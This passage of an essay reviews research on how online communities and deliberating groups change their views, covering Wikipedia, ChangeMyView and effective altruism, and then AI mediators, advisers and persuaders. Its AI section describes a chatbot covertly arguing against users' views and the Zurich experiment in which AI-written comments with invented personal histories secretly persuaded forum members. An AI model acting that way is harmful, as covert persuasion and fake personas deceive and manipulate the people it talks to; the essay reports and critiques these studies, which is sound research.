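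False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more negative votes but also more positive ones from people correcting them, and the two cancelled out. Up-votes led to more up-votes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. One of the researchers adds in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) that the extra up-vote didn't seem to attract a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions of the comments.

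A 25% higher score for one comment won't change a community's values. Boosts to thousands of comments should mostly cancel out if they are random, but not if an organised group gives them all to one side.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large such a group would have to be. The researchers put 194 people into ten online communities of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Each pair earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Each community soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who were told to keep using a different name whatever happened.

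In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25% of the members, it failed, and on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted the new name, and in several groups nearly all of them did. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

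The sharp threshold comes from feedback. Suppose members remember their last 12 encounters and use whichever name they met more often. If 20% of the group push the new name, a given member has about a 0.4% chance of having met it at least seven times. If 25% push it, the chance is 1.4%. Each member who switches then makes the new name more common for everyone else. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% isn't a universal figure. In their model, the threshold is higher when people have longer memories, though still well below half.

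The minority won by persistence alone, since no name for a face is better than another. People who care about an existing norm would probably resist more. But a deliberation that settles questions according to what most members do could be vulnerable to the same tactic, particularly if a few people can pretend to be many, as on Croatian Wikipedia.

These experiments tested tastes, votes on comments, opinions on unfamiliar issues and names for faces, but none tested moral views that people had thought through. In the song and party experiments, participants took part once and couldn't talk to one another, so nobody could point out that a popular choice was a mistake. Discussion might correct more accidents, but it might also increase the pressure to conform, as Macy and colleagues expected it would in a chat room.

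### Wikipedia's editions as repeated runs

Outside the laboratory, Wikipedia's language editions come closest to repeated runs, and they often differ a great deal. *Temporal patterns of preferences through Wikipedia editing in different languages* (2026) cites Hecht and Gergle's finding that more than 74% of the concepts covered across 25 editions appeared in only one. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which Oeberst and colleagues examined articles about 35 conflicts between groups and found that each edition portrayed its own side as less immoral and less responsible for the conflict than the other.

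Measuring such differences is harder than it looks. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, used software that gives each article a position according to its meaning, and compared 150 concepts across 20 editions. Even for chemical elements, numbers and colours, which mean much the same everywhere, the average distance between articles was 3.6 times as large for some pairs of languages as for others. Much of that reflects how well the software handles each pair. Chen therefore subtracted it:

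adjusted distance = distance for this concept − average distance for the neutral concepts in the same two languages

If two articles on prayer are 0.30 apart, and articles on elements and colours in the same two languages are 0.20 apart on average, the adjusted distance is 0.10. Articles on religion were significantly further apart than the neutral ones, which fits the idea that communities agree less on questions that are harder to settle with evidence. But Chen compared one version of each article from each edition, so "convergence" in the title refers to how similar the articles are rather than to a change over time.

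There is very little evidence about change over time. Gottschalk and Demidova (2017), in *Analysing Temporal Evolution of Interlingual Wikipedia Article Pairs*, built a tool that tracks how similar two articles are from year to year and loaded it with 79 pairs. They describe in detail one pair about a medieval manuscript, the Codex Aureus of St. Emmeram. The English article was a few sentences long when German editors wrote a much longer one in 2008. Similarity was low for about two years, rose sharply when editors adapted parts of the German text for the English article, and then fell slightly as each community made its own changes. Gottschalk and Demidova don't report whether the 79 pairs as a whole converged or diverged, and nobody seems to have answered that question for Wikipedia in general.

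Versions of the manuscript article became more similar because people copied it, which is common. *Ongoing Events in Wikipedia* (2018) traced articles on the Brexit referendum in 48 editions and on Britain's withdrawal from the EU in 59, and found that some had begun as direct translations. Hwang and Shaw found that the rules shared by the largest editions are mostly old, which suggests that the editions' rules have since diverged.

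Editions can also agree because they share a bias. *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (2017) counted the years mentioned in articles about every UN member state in 30 editions. All 30 gave more space to recent events than to distant ones. Perhaps recent events are more important to a country's history, but editors everywhere also find them easier to remember and to source. Either explanation would produce equally strong agreement, so agreement alone can't show that a group has reasoned well.

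Differences between the editions are also hard to interpret, because the editions started from different points. Polish and Japanese editors grew up with different schoolbooks and newspapers, and would probably write different articles about religion even if chance played no part. In the music experiment, random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, so the researchers could attribute the extra differences to social influence and luck.

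### Communities that split

The two halves of a split community share a history until the split, but they are hard to compare fairly because members choose which half to join, usually according to the disagreement that caused it. If the two groups differ widely ten years later, much of the difference may have been there on the first day, as it was when a new forum replaced r/Incels.

Researchers do not appear to have followed both halves of a split community for years while measuring their norms. Even if they did, any differences could come from who joined each half. A site could avoid this problem by randomly assigning new members to one of several identical forums, as Salganik and colleagues assigned participants to their music worlds, and then not intervening for a few years. Members could argue, write rules and change their minds, none of which the music experiment allowed.

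## Do communities that set out to reason carefully do better?

On ChangeMyView, a subreddit that opened in January 2013, people post an opinion so that strangers will argue against it. In the busier discussions, about 30% of the original posters say their view has changed. This is some of the best evidence that a community's rules and habits can help its members respond to arguments.

### How ChangeMyView works

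People who post on ChangeMyView must hold the opinion they post, be open to changing it and explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters. They must also be ready to start answering replies within three hours, according to *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018). Challengers have rules too, such as a ban on posting a link without an argument, and moderators enforce them.

If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster answers it with a delta (the Greek letter Δ) and explains how and why their view changed. A program confirms each delta and keeps a public ranking of who has earned the most. On most of Reddit, people gain standing by writing what the group already approves of. On this forum they can also gain it by persuading someone who disagrees, and being persuaded fulfills the forum's purpose. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) reports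 that the forum had over 3 million users by March 2023. The deltas have made it popular with researchers, including a team that secretly tested AI-written comments on its members.

### What persuades people there

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than 20,000 discussions from the forum's first 32 months. The 30% figure comes from discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster.

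Posters were more likely to change their view when more people challenged them, perhaps because they heard a wider range of arguments or because they gave in to being outnumbered. To separate these explanations, Tan and colleagues compared single branches of discussion with the same number of replies, since people within a branch mostly argue about the same point. Branches with one challenger earned deltas more often than branches with several. This is encouraging for the reasons test, because being outnumbered doesn't seem to be enough to persuade people. However, branches with several challengers may also have done worse because weak arguments attract more people trying to repair them.

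Persistence didn't help much either. A few exchanges with the poster raised a challenger's chances, but after five rounds almost nobody succeeded. Timing mattered more than it would if only the quality of an argument counted. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to arrive were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Arriving early also helped people who were new to the forum, so the advantage wasn't just because experienced debaters reply sooner.

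To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each winning reply with a losing reply that used similar vocabulary and answered the same post. Winning replies tended to be longer and calmer, with more links and more words that the poster hadn't used, which may be a sign of new information. A model given only the overlap between a reply's words and the poster's picked the winner in about 65% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They don't claim that any of these features changed people's minds.

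In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) reanalysed the same collection of discussions, using a language model to label replies for ten kinds of persuasion. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn a delta. Replies that attacked the poster's assumptions were less likely to earn one, and those that used logic and evidence were slightly less likely. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a concession shows the poster some common ground, which makes the evidence that follows easier to take in.

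"Logic and evidence" was the most common label, and the model could apply it to any reply that mentioned evidence, even one that used it badly, so the results for that label don't show that evidence backfires. Tan and colleagues found that links helped to change minds. *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study which found that factual evidence also helped on the forum. It helped no more on moral questions than on others, although people offered more of it there.

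### Do deltas record changes in values?

Someone can give a delta because they learned a fact, without changing what they care about. In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied the role of values. They used a language model to label which of 19 values, drawn from an expanded version of Schwartz's list, each person endorsed or opposed in one-on-one exchanges between a poster and a challenger. The distance between the two people is the number of values on which they took opposite sides, divided by the number they both mentioned. If both mention ten values and clash on two, the distance is 0.2.

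In a sample of 135 posts, the odds of a challenger earning a delta were about 32% lower for each standard deviation of extra distance between the values the challenger and poster expressed over the whole conversation. Distance in the opening exchange didn't predict who earned a delta. A second sample, of 704 challengers and nearly 12,000 exchanges, compared the poster's values with those the challenger usually expressed elsewhere on the forum, and the odds were only about 8% lower for each standard deviation. Successful challengers didn't depart further from their usual values than unsuccessful ones.

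Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh think successful challengers come to emphasise values the poster already holds. Alternatively, posters who are starting to agree may begin to talk like the person persuading them. Successful exchanges were also longer, and the analysis didn't adjust for length.

On either reading, the study gives little reason to think that ChangeMyView changes people's values. The findings fit better with the idea that people change their minds when someone shows them that another position serves values they already have. Changing their minds this way is an improvement in reasoning, but it is least likely to happen between people whose values conflict, and their disagreements would be the hardest for a long deliberation to settle.

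### Do changes of mind last?

A delta records only the change of view that someone was willing to announce at the time. To find out whether anything changed afterwards, Petruzzellis and colleagues followed about 29,000 people who had posted on ChangeMyView about social or political subjects. They compared which of 51 political subreddits each person commented in during the year before and the year after the post.

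Overall, people who had given a delta were no more likely to join or leave a subreddit than those who hadn't. Seven subreddits were exceptions, most of them satirical. For example, people who had given a delta were roughly 20% more likely to leave r/The_Donald, but this seems to coincide with Reddit restricting and eventually banning it.

This doesn't show whether deltas mark lasting changes of opinion, because someone who changes their mind about speed limits has no reason to discuss politics somewhere else. Most of the opinion changes among the Dallas voters had disappeared ten months later, and researchers would have to question ChangeMyView's posters again to learn whether theirs also disappear.

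ChangeMyView may mainly attract people who were already open to change, which is a reason to doubt how much credit the forum deserves. In the same study, Petruzzellis and colleagues matched its posters with similar users of r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. ChangeMyView's posters had about 50% higher odds of later changing which political subreddits they used. That gap was larger than any overall difference between posters who gave deltas and those who didn't.

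### Neutral articles, unchanged editors

People on ChangeMyView can part without agreeing, whereas Wikipedia's editors have to produce a single article. Editors who think an article is slanted can put a notice at the top disputing its neutrality. Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein (2018), in *Mind Your POV*, studied what happened to about 1,700 articles after such a notice appeared. They used ten lists of words that can reveal an attitude, including Wikipedia's own list of words to watch. In one typical correction, an editor replaced "dictated" with "overseen".

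The researchers compared the trend over the 40 revisions before each notice with the trend over the 40 after it. Loaded words from nine of the ten lists became less common relative to the earlier trend. By the end, strongly subjective words had fallen by 8.7% and words on Wikipedia's own list by 5.4%.

They then followed 4,378 editors whose wording someone else had corrected for neutrality. These editors used fewer words from four of the lists, and their use of negative words fell by 13.5%. Their use of words from the other six lists, including Wikipedia's own, didn't change significantly. Discussing the correction with the other editor made little difference. Wikipedia didn't notify people directly when someone corrected their wording, so many may never have noticed.

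A community can therefore apply a norm fairly well even if many members haven't absorbed it, as long as enough others correct their work. The evidence that the notices improved the articles is good but not conclusive. Editors are likely to add a notice when an article is at its worst, so some improvement might have followed anyway, and the study had no comparison group of similar articles without notices. Counting loaded words also can't show whether an article is fair, because an article can leave out one side without using loaded words.

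Research on political slant has similar findings. *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, 2016) found that Wikipedia contributors tended to edit articles that leaned against their own views, and that experienced contributors became less extreme over time. The study covered over 70,000 articles on US politics and more than two million contributors, according to Digitopoly's *Wikipedia and Political Discourse* (2016).

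The later version of this work, *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, finds that 80–90% of the shift toward more moderate content came from biased contributors writing less. At most a fifth came from contributors moderating the political views they expressed, even though the site requires sources and makes opponents work together.

Meeting extreme contributors from the other side seems to have helped cause both changes. The study cautiously advises managers to let the most biased contributors leave if more moderate people can replace them. That may be good advice for someone who wants better articles, but it depends on knowing who is biased, and in Steinsson's account of the neutrality rule, each side thought the other was biased.

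### Do politically mixed teams write better articles?

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, compared the quality of more than 200,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 to +1 by how much text they had added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. They measured the political diversity of each article's editors as the variance of those scores. A program trained on editors' ratings of articles placed each article in one of six quality classes.

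More diverse teams produced better articles in all three subjects, even after the researchers adjusted for the article's length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. Each extra unit of variance multiplied an article's odds of being in a higher quality class by 18.57 for politics, 2.06 for social issues and 1.90 for science.

The politics figure sounds enormous because the unit is enormous. A variance of 1 would require a team split evenly between people at the two extremes, while the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. Going from no variance to 0.04 multiplies the odds by

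18.57^0.04 ≈ 1.12

That is an increase of about 12% for political articles. For the other two subjects, the same calculation gives about 3%.

The discussion pages suggest how mixed teams might help. The most diverse third of teams covered a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least diverse third but used a much wider vocabulary. More diverse teams also argued at greater length, were less hostile and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. One surveyed editor described an intense conflict over an article related to homosexuality and admitted that it had improved the article. Conflicts between a lone editor and a like-minded group were more bitter and often ended in bans.

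The political scores are rough. Among 28 American editors who answered the survey, the scores had a correlation of 0.35 with party identification. The quality program learned from Wikipedia editors' ratings, so it measures how closely an article resembles what they consider good and doesn't independently test fairness. Editors also joined teams by choice, and those who choose to work with political opponents may be unusually patient. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that randomly assembled teams might not do as well.

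### How effective altruists changed their priorities

Two other communities discuss values much more directly. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum about how to reason well. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many people belong to both communities, including many who support a long reflection. MacAskill and Ord helped found effective altruism.

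Effective altruists have surveyed themselves in most years since 2014. In the early surveys, global poverty was clearly the most popular cause. Support later shifted towards reducing risks to humanity's long-term future, especially from AI, and the most involved members favoured this work most strongly. But each survey includes only people who choose to answer, so turnover could account for much of the shift.

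Turnover may well have been high. One member listed 38 acquaintances who had joined about five years earlier and checked how committed they still were. Of the 16 who had given about half their income, or made a comparable commitment, 9 had kept it up, as had 8 of the 22 who had given about a tenth or the equivalent. Altogether, 55% had cut back noticeably or left. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of this size would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Among the 17 people who started the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, about three quarters were still highly dedicated after six and a half years.

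If a movement loses half its members in five years but still doubles in size, three quarters of its members are newcomers. Its priorities could then shift a lot without anyone changing their mind, as in the example forum.

Some individuals did change. Marisa, a member who wrote an undergraduate thesis on the subject, interviewed 18 effective altruists, and nine had changed the cause they worked on or supported. Three felt they had moved away from the movement's values because of burnout, conflict with other members or leaving a city with an active group. None had left entirely. People who had lost interest were hard to recruit, so the sample heavily overrepresents those who stayed committed.

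Fifteen of the 18 said that losing their connection to the community in some way would make them stop being effective altruists. This is awkward for a movement that asks people to follow arguments, since the case for helping strangers is just as strong in a town without a local group. Their answers support Wei Dai's suspicion that people hold many of their beliefs partly for social reasons. But members who leave haven't necessarily changed their values. Someone who joined to fight poverty may still care about it and leave because the movement's priorities changed.

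### Was it the arguments?

Arguments may well have persuaded many of those who changed their priorities. One argument was that far more people could live in the future than are alive today, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction might do more good than a large reduction in poverty now. Members published this argument, objections to it and replies to the objections, which is the kind of evidence that counts under the reasons test.

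But during the same years, large donors also put more money into reducing risks from AI. The grants and jobs they paid for attracted people who already cared about the subject and gave everyone else an incentive to find the arguments convincing. Leaders may have had a similar effect. MacAskill and Ord first became known for urging people to give to poverty charities, and later wrote influential books about the long-term future. Readers who followed them in this shift may have weighed the arguments or simply trusted the two men.

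Progress in AI could also explain the shift. This explanation is more reassuring, because a community should worry more about a technology as it becomes more powerful. But it fits the later years best, since the shift was well under way before ChatGPT appeared.

Surveys taken after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 can't separate these explanations, because they can't isolate the effect of losing its money. FTX's founder had promised large sums for long-term causes, so interest in those causes should have fallen if funding had been driving members' priorities. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which gave people a new reason to think about AI.

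Even a complete record of who changed their priorities and when wouldn't show whether their values had changed. Suppose two donors both think a project has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion lives, or 10,000 lives on average. The first comes to believe that the chance is one in 10,000. The second still thinks it is one in a million, but decides that future generations matter as well, and so counts 100 times as many lives. Both now put the project's value at a million lives, and both would tell a survey that their priority had changed, although only the second has changed their values.

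LessWrong is less useful for this question. Yudkowsky was already worried about AI before he founded the site, and people who shared that worry had a good reason to join. Its members' concern about AI may be justified, but they didn't reach it as an unguided group starting from a neutral position.

### Which features make the difference?

The evidence of a causal effect is strongest for shared standards, though mostly for their effect on what people write and how they discuss things. In the randomised Finnish experiment, rules and a moderator kept groups from becoming more extreme. Wikipedia's neutrality notices changed the trend in articles' wording. In UChicago News' *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, James Evans, one of Shi's co-authors, attributes mixed teams' productivity to Wikipedia's culture of appealing to guidelines. He expects that a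 community without such guidelines would have shorter conversations and produce worse work.

The evidence that mixed membership helps is only correlational, and causation could partly run the other way, because a community that argues fairly is more likely to keep members from both sides. Kharazian and colleagues cite Shi's results to explain why political division might have been a strength for Serbian Wikipedia, but this is one case, and the recent bans there have made it less clear. Any benefit may also be limited to a few busy pages. In *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*, Greenstein and Zhu found that articles on US politics became more neutral as more people contributed, but that most articles attracted little attention and changed only slightly.

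Sources that readers can check probably help with factual questions. But the link between sources and deltas is weak evidence for this, because people who take the trouble to find a source are likely to argue better in other ways too.

It is hardest to tell whether recording changes of mind has any effect. ChangeMyView has used deltas almost from the start, so there is no earlier period to compare. Making concessions public and respectable may well encourage people to admit they were wrong. But a forum that attracts open-minded people would record many changes of mind even if deltas only made those changes easier to count.

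## What changes when AI takes part in the discussion?

Nearly everyone who argued in the communities described so far was a person. In most proposals for a long deliberation, people would have help from AI. An AI could mediate by drafting statements that a whole group might accept, advise people privately before they speak, try to persuade them openly or in secret, or join as a member and post like anyone else. Researchers have tested all four roles, mostly since 2024.

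### A machine that drafts common ground

The best-known AI mediator is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people deliberating rationally under ideal conditions would come to agree. It worked with small groups, usually of five, on British political questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talked to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes:

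1. Each member privately wrote a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used the predictions as votes to choose the best ones.
4. The members ranked those drafts themselves, then privately criticised the winner.
5. The system used the criticisms to write revised drafts, and the members voted again.

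The voting rule compares drafts in pairs. Suppose five members are choosing between a draft that supports letting 16-year-olds vote, one that opposes it and a compromise. Two members like the supporting draft best, two like the opposing draft best, and all four rank the compromise second. If the fifth member likes the compromise best, it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two. If the fifth likes the supporting draft best, that draft wins by the same margin. So the rule can select a compromise, but it can also give a bare majority its first choice.

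Members preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so this is weak evidence about how the machine compares with professionals. Members also preferred the revised statements to the first ones about two thirds of the time. In a separate test, revisions that used the criticisms did better than revisions that ignored them.

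Groups became less divided too. Agreement, which Tessler and colleagues measured as the gap between the shares of members on each side, rose by about eight percentage points. The proportion of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. This supports the Finnish finding that the way people discuss an issue matters more than the information they receive. The AI may not have been essential, because opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

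Minority views gained weight in the statements, even though minorities tended to lose supporters. Minorities averaged 29% of members, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. But the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions, while the minority grew in only 20–26%.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. These shifts don't clearly pass the convergence test, because the same machine wrote every group's statements and so the groups weren't independent. The researchers looked for signs that slanted statements had caused the shifts and found none.

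### Is agreement the right goal?

Several critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion organised to produce consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choices of what to maximise, what data to train on and how to combine opinions already reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

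The machine's developers partly accept this last point. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that the voting rule could be changed to amplify minorities. They see this as an advantage, because anyone can inspect the rule. But whoever sets the rule also has a power over the outcome that ordinary members lack, much like the founder of a subreddit.

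*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is about disputes such as abortion, where each side has a coherent set of values and there may be no principled middle ground. It criticises chatbot studies that count any move toward the middle of a scale as success. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, may be tired, or may be deferring to a machine that sounds authoritative. The score is the same in each case, so it can't show whether the change passes the reasons test.

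Their alternative, a prototype called CONSIDER, doesn't aim at agreement. Users enter their view and the values behind it, then get a summary they can correct. A separate model writes a profile of an opponent with different values, and another argues from that profile. The profile is fixed in advance, which is meant to stop the opponent from giving way to please the user. At the end, the user gets an analysis of where the two sides agreed and differed.

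Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER helps. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and discussed its risks, including that people might come to prefer arguing with a machine, adopt its wording for their own values, or become more entrenched in their views. Language models may also offer a narrower range of opponents than they appear to.

DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, is concerned about how AI affects the people who deliberate. Its July report, *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), lists seven abilities that people develop by deliberating: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. It distinguishes AI that helps people exercise an ability from AI that replaces it. Live translation supports dialogue because it lets people answer one another directly. But a program that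 writes a consensus statement without the members ever meeting, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does, replaces the experience of hearing an opponent out.

The report makes an argument but doesn't measure whether anyone's abilities decline. The concern is much more serious for a deliberation that lasts decades than for one that lasts an afternoon, because later members would have to learn to deliberate from earlier ones. Some designers want to go further and delegate the discussion itself to AI. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because people still have to read, write and come back even when the mediator is fast. Chwalisz and colleagues classify AI agents that stand in for participants as replacements.

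People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If those people stayed away, a long deliberation would have a turnover problem from the start.

### Private advisers

Most people who use AI to think about politics or ethics will probably do so alone. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared the effect of conversations with AI to that of discussion among people. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six chatbots, and most of them discussed policy proposals with it for about ten minutes. The 65 proposals came from four earlier Deliberative Polls, including the one in Dallas.

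Opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. A control group that talked to the chatbots about travel did not show this pattern. This is mildly reassuring about the advice, if moderated discussion among people is a good standard.

However, the chatbots didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average gap between them had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls. After the chatbot conversations it was 0.03 points wider, which could easily be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, though they didn't test this. The result fits the idea that the Dallas voters became less polarized partly because they met one another.

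All six chatbots changed opinions in much the same way. As in the random-walk model, an influence that everyone shares doesn't average out. If a billion people consult chatbots from several companies and the chatbots all lean the same way, the variety of companies gives little protection against that shared influence.

An adviser can also ask questions and leave the answers to the user. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in groups of three. For seven minutes before a group discussion, participants either talked to a chatbot that asked about their assumptions and their opponents' reasons, answered similar questions in writing on their own, or watched an unrelated video.

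The groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, with 62% of them scoring above the median video group. Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. By the end, opinions had moved by about the same amount in all three conditions. People who had used the chatbot did more of their reconsidering before the discussion, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have pushed them further than they would have gone anyway.

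The chatbot helped groups whose members disagreed but made no difference in groups without opposing views, so this method may do little for the like-minded communities that most need help. The same language model that asked the questions also produced the quality scores. Li and colleagues checked those scores against another model and against human judgments of 108 messages.

### How far can a chatbot move people?

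A chatbot told to persuade has a much larger effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Giving a model information about the person added less than half a point. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

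People respond best to information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone who changes their mind after hearing 25 factual claims will sincerely say that the evidence convinced them, although some of it was false. A researcher who applies the reasons test therefore has to check whether the reasons are true, and a community would have to do the same as fast as AI produces them.

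There is much less evidence on moral views. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was high and for strictness if it was low. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the two-week follow-up. For the 26 who had also given low ratings, these rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and were 4.7 at the follow-up.

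These shifts lasted better than the political ones, but the title overstates what the experiment shows. Judging a manager less harshly is a small change, and two weeks is a short time. Extreme ratings also tend to drift toward the middle when people answer again, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Ratings in the comparison condition didn't move, but on average they had started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. A larger study that pushed people in random directions would be more convincing.

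People in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot secretly argues during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for a month. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used a normal version, and some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

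The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the 0.034 from eight weeks of secret persuasion. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation moved answers by about 21 percentage points and the secret persuasion by about 1.

The secret version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never came across the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Even among users who did hear its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated this version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

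This is good evidence that one hidden instruction could not quickly change a population's politics, but weaker evidence about a process that lasts for decades. If 0.034 standard deviations accumulated every eight weeks, the total after ten years would be about 2.2, a very large change. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the effect would accumulate, and it did not grow in the weekly surveys. But a group with no correcting force can't resist a steady push in one direction, and eight weeks is too short to rule out such a push.

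### The secret experiment on ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich had already tested AI persuasion on a real forum, ChangeMyView, where they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling members or moderators. Some comments responded only to the post. Others also used a second model's guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's earlier writing. A third set came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Several accounts used invented personal histories to support their arguments, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

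The researchers told the moderators when they had finished, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. They also said the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the university's ethics commission. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone. The researchers replied that a person had checked every comment for harm and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

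A draft summary reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. That figure is hard to interpret because the team didn't randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters, and some of the advantage may have come from speed, since early replies earn more deltas. Nobody checked whether these posters still held their new views a month later. Personalised comments did little better than generic ones, which matches what Hackenburg and colleagues found.

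The experiment shows that AI could take part in a careful, well-moderated forum for months and earn deltas, the forum's main mark of respect. According to the draft, no member voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. The experiment also weakens the case for treating deltas as evidence of good reasoning, because members reasonably give weight to personal experience, and some of the experiences in the AI comments were made up.

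### When people and models learn from each other

Each of these experiments studied influence in one direction, from AI to people. But developers also train models on what people write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that the two kinds of influence can form a loop:

1. A model learns what people believe.
2. It repeats those beliefs to its users.
3. The users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident.
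4. The next model learns from these more confident users.

Each time round, the same evidence counts again. Diversity falls, and the group may end up certain of something false.

In their mathematical version, one model and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone receives a little new evidence each round. The model gives each person's reported confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the model's a weight of λ₂. The outcome depends on the product

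(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Each trip round the loop multiplies the confidence people have borrowed from one another by this number. If it is 0.9, less than 1% of the borrowed confidence is left after 50 trips, so new evidence dominates and the group finds the truth. If it is 1.1, the borrowed confidence grows about 117-fold over 50 trips. New evidence arrives at a constant rate, so the borrowed confidence outweighs it, and the group settles on a wrong answer that depends on its early errors. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

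This is worse than in the DeGroot model, where members only average opinions and so never become overconfident. Evidence also stops protecting against drift, because people no longer respond to it even though it keeps arriving. However, the result depends on nobody noticing the double counting. People who knew that the AI was partly repeating their own views could discount its output. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a bigger crowd, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

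They illustrated the loop with 100 simulated people, played by the model GPT-4.1-Nano, who began with opinions taken from ChangeMyView posts. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising what they all believed. During the simulation, opinions on all four topics bunched together near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and gave them no new evidence. The simulation shows what the loop could look like, but it is weak evidence that real people would behave this way.

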